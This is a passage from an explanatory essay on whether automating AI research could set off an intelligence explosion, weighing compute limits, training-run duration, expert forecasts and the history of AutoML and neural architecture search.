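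The problem is more serious if experiments have to be large. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing power, but they described their results as inconclusive in a later paper with Cunningham.

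There is better evidence that many discoveries pay off only at large scale. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress in pretraining was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case, in which a model's capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is the computing used for training. If $T$ is 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 then adds nothing until someone buys more chips.

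One reply is that researchers have found algorithms for large models because they expected to have large computers. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that such algorithms would bring equally large gains.

Another reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones, but past results are mixed. Settings found with the μP method carried over to a much larger model, but in many of the searches for the Lion optimiser, gains on small tasks did not carry over to larger ones. Better algorithms do not automatically solve the problem, because they make the largest training runs more efficient as well as the experiments, so the gap between the two stays the same.

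Companies can also buy more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has been doubling about every seven months, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more of it. This feedback loop is slower than one that involves only software, because factories and data centres take years to build.

Limited computing power probably holds back some kinds of design much more than others. An agent can test a faster kernel or a better harness at full size within minutes or hours, but a new architecture or optimiser may show its value only in a training run that no company can afford to repeat many times. Automation should therefore speed up work on kernels and harnesses first, and be limited by computing power mainly when it is applied to how models learn.

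### The time each round takes

Even with unlimited chips, some work has to happen in sequence. A large training run can take three months or more, and its results help to decide what to try next. In some economic models, growth becomes infinite in a finite time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this can happen only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress could still be faster than exponential without such a rapid decrease.

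This objection is strong against an intelligence explosion as Cunningham and colleagues define it, with capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. It is weaker against Chan and colleagues' definition, which only requires that years of progress take months or less. Companies can also shorten a round by post-training an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

Having many researchers doesn't remove this limit. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell argued that limits on working in parallel could delay a runaway even after AI has taken over research. The models behind the estimates of $r$ are also least reliable for a runaway, since economists have tested them mainly on industries that grow by a few percent a year.

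### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of automated AI research have moved back and forth. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *AI Futures Model*, which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from expecting smaller gains in research speed before automation is complete. By November 2026 the group had reversed direction. The reference list of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) gives the subtitle of the group's latest update as "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Two such large revisions within a year are a reason to treat any single date with caution.

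In a small METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 8%. These figures predate most of the agents that now write code at AI companies. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are about different things, since a system could build its successor without tripling the pace of AI progress.

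Chan and colleagues note that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI will complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. These extrapolations extend METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, a length that has doubled about every three months since 2024. Most of METR's tasks are scored automatically, unlike the open questions in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The trend is therefore good evidence that agents will handle longer well-defined tasks, but weaker evidence that they will run whole research projects.

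Chan's and Cunningham's groups differ in tone but largely agree on where AI stands now. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham's threshold, accept that AI has not reached it, and expect newer systems to be close. They stress the danger because governments would need to prepare before an acceleration began. Genewein and colleagues also think that recursive improvement could make growth faster than exponential. They add that such growth normally meets friction in finite systems and flattens into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

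Peter Bentley, a computer scientist who holds that a self-improving system must also improve its own hardware, told Live Science that it is "nonsense" to expect AI to start producing better and better AI by itself. He points out that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have improved systems through feedback for decades, and that the hard part is doing the research for a more powerful successor without human expertise. He is right that a feedback loop is not enough to cause a runaway. But AI progress could still accelerate greatly for a time without AI building its own chips, if better software raised research effort faster than ideas became harder to find. The long history of feedback methods doesn't show whether this is happening now.

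Any acceleration might also be limited to some kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than in AI's usefulness across the economy. Agents can train themselves on checked results without human examples, whereas progress in biology, for instance, may have to wait for slow experiments.

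### What the record of AutoML and NAS adds

Earlier automation offers a partial test of these arguments. Between 2016 and 2018, the compute needed for a neural architecture search fell by a factor of almost 45,000, while the error on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one percentage point. The error fell so little because the best designs in the search space were only a little better than the ones people already had. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of temporary growth spurt whenever AI improves one component that is close to its ceiling or depends on others that AI cannot improve.

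Algorithmic efficiency rose at a fairly steady rate throughout those years. This could mean that AutoML and NAS contributed little, or that they helped just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The overall rate is consistent with both explanations, but it does show that researchers can automate a substantial part of design without any visible jump in progress. A new method's success on its own task therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on the field.

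The record is much less informative about feedback. An image classifier designed by NAS could not help run the next search, so $S$ did not grow with $A$, and the old searches could not have started a runaway however good they were. Language models changed this because they can now be both the designer and the thing being designed. In the most direct experiment so far, the ignition test of AIDE², the improved designer showed no clear advantage. Extrapolating from AutoML alone would therefore mean assuming that the new loop adds nothing, while extrapolating from the feedback model alone would mean assuming that AI research cannot run out of good ideas the way a search space runs out of good designs.
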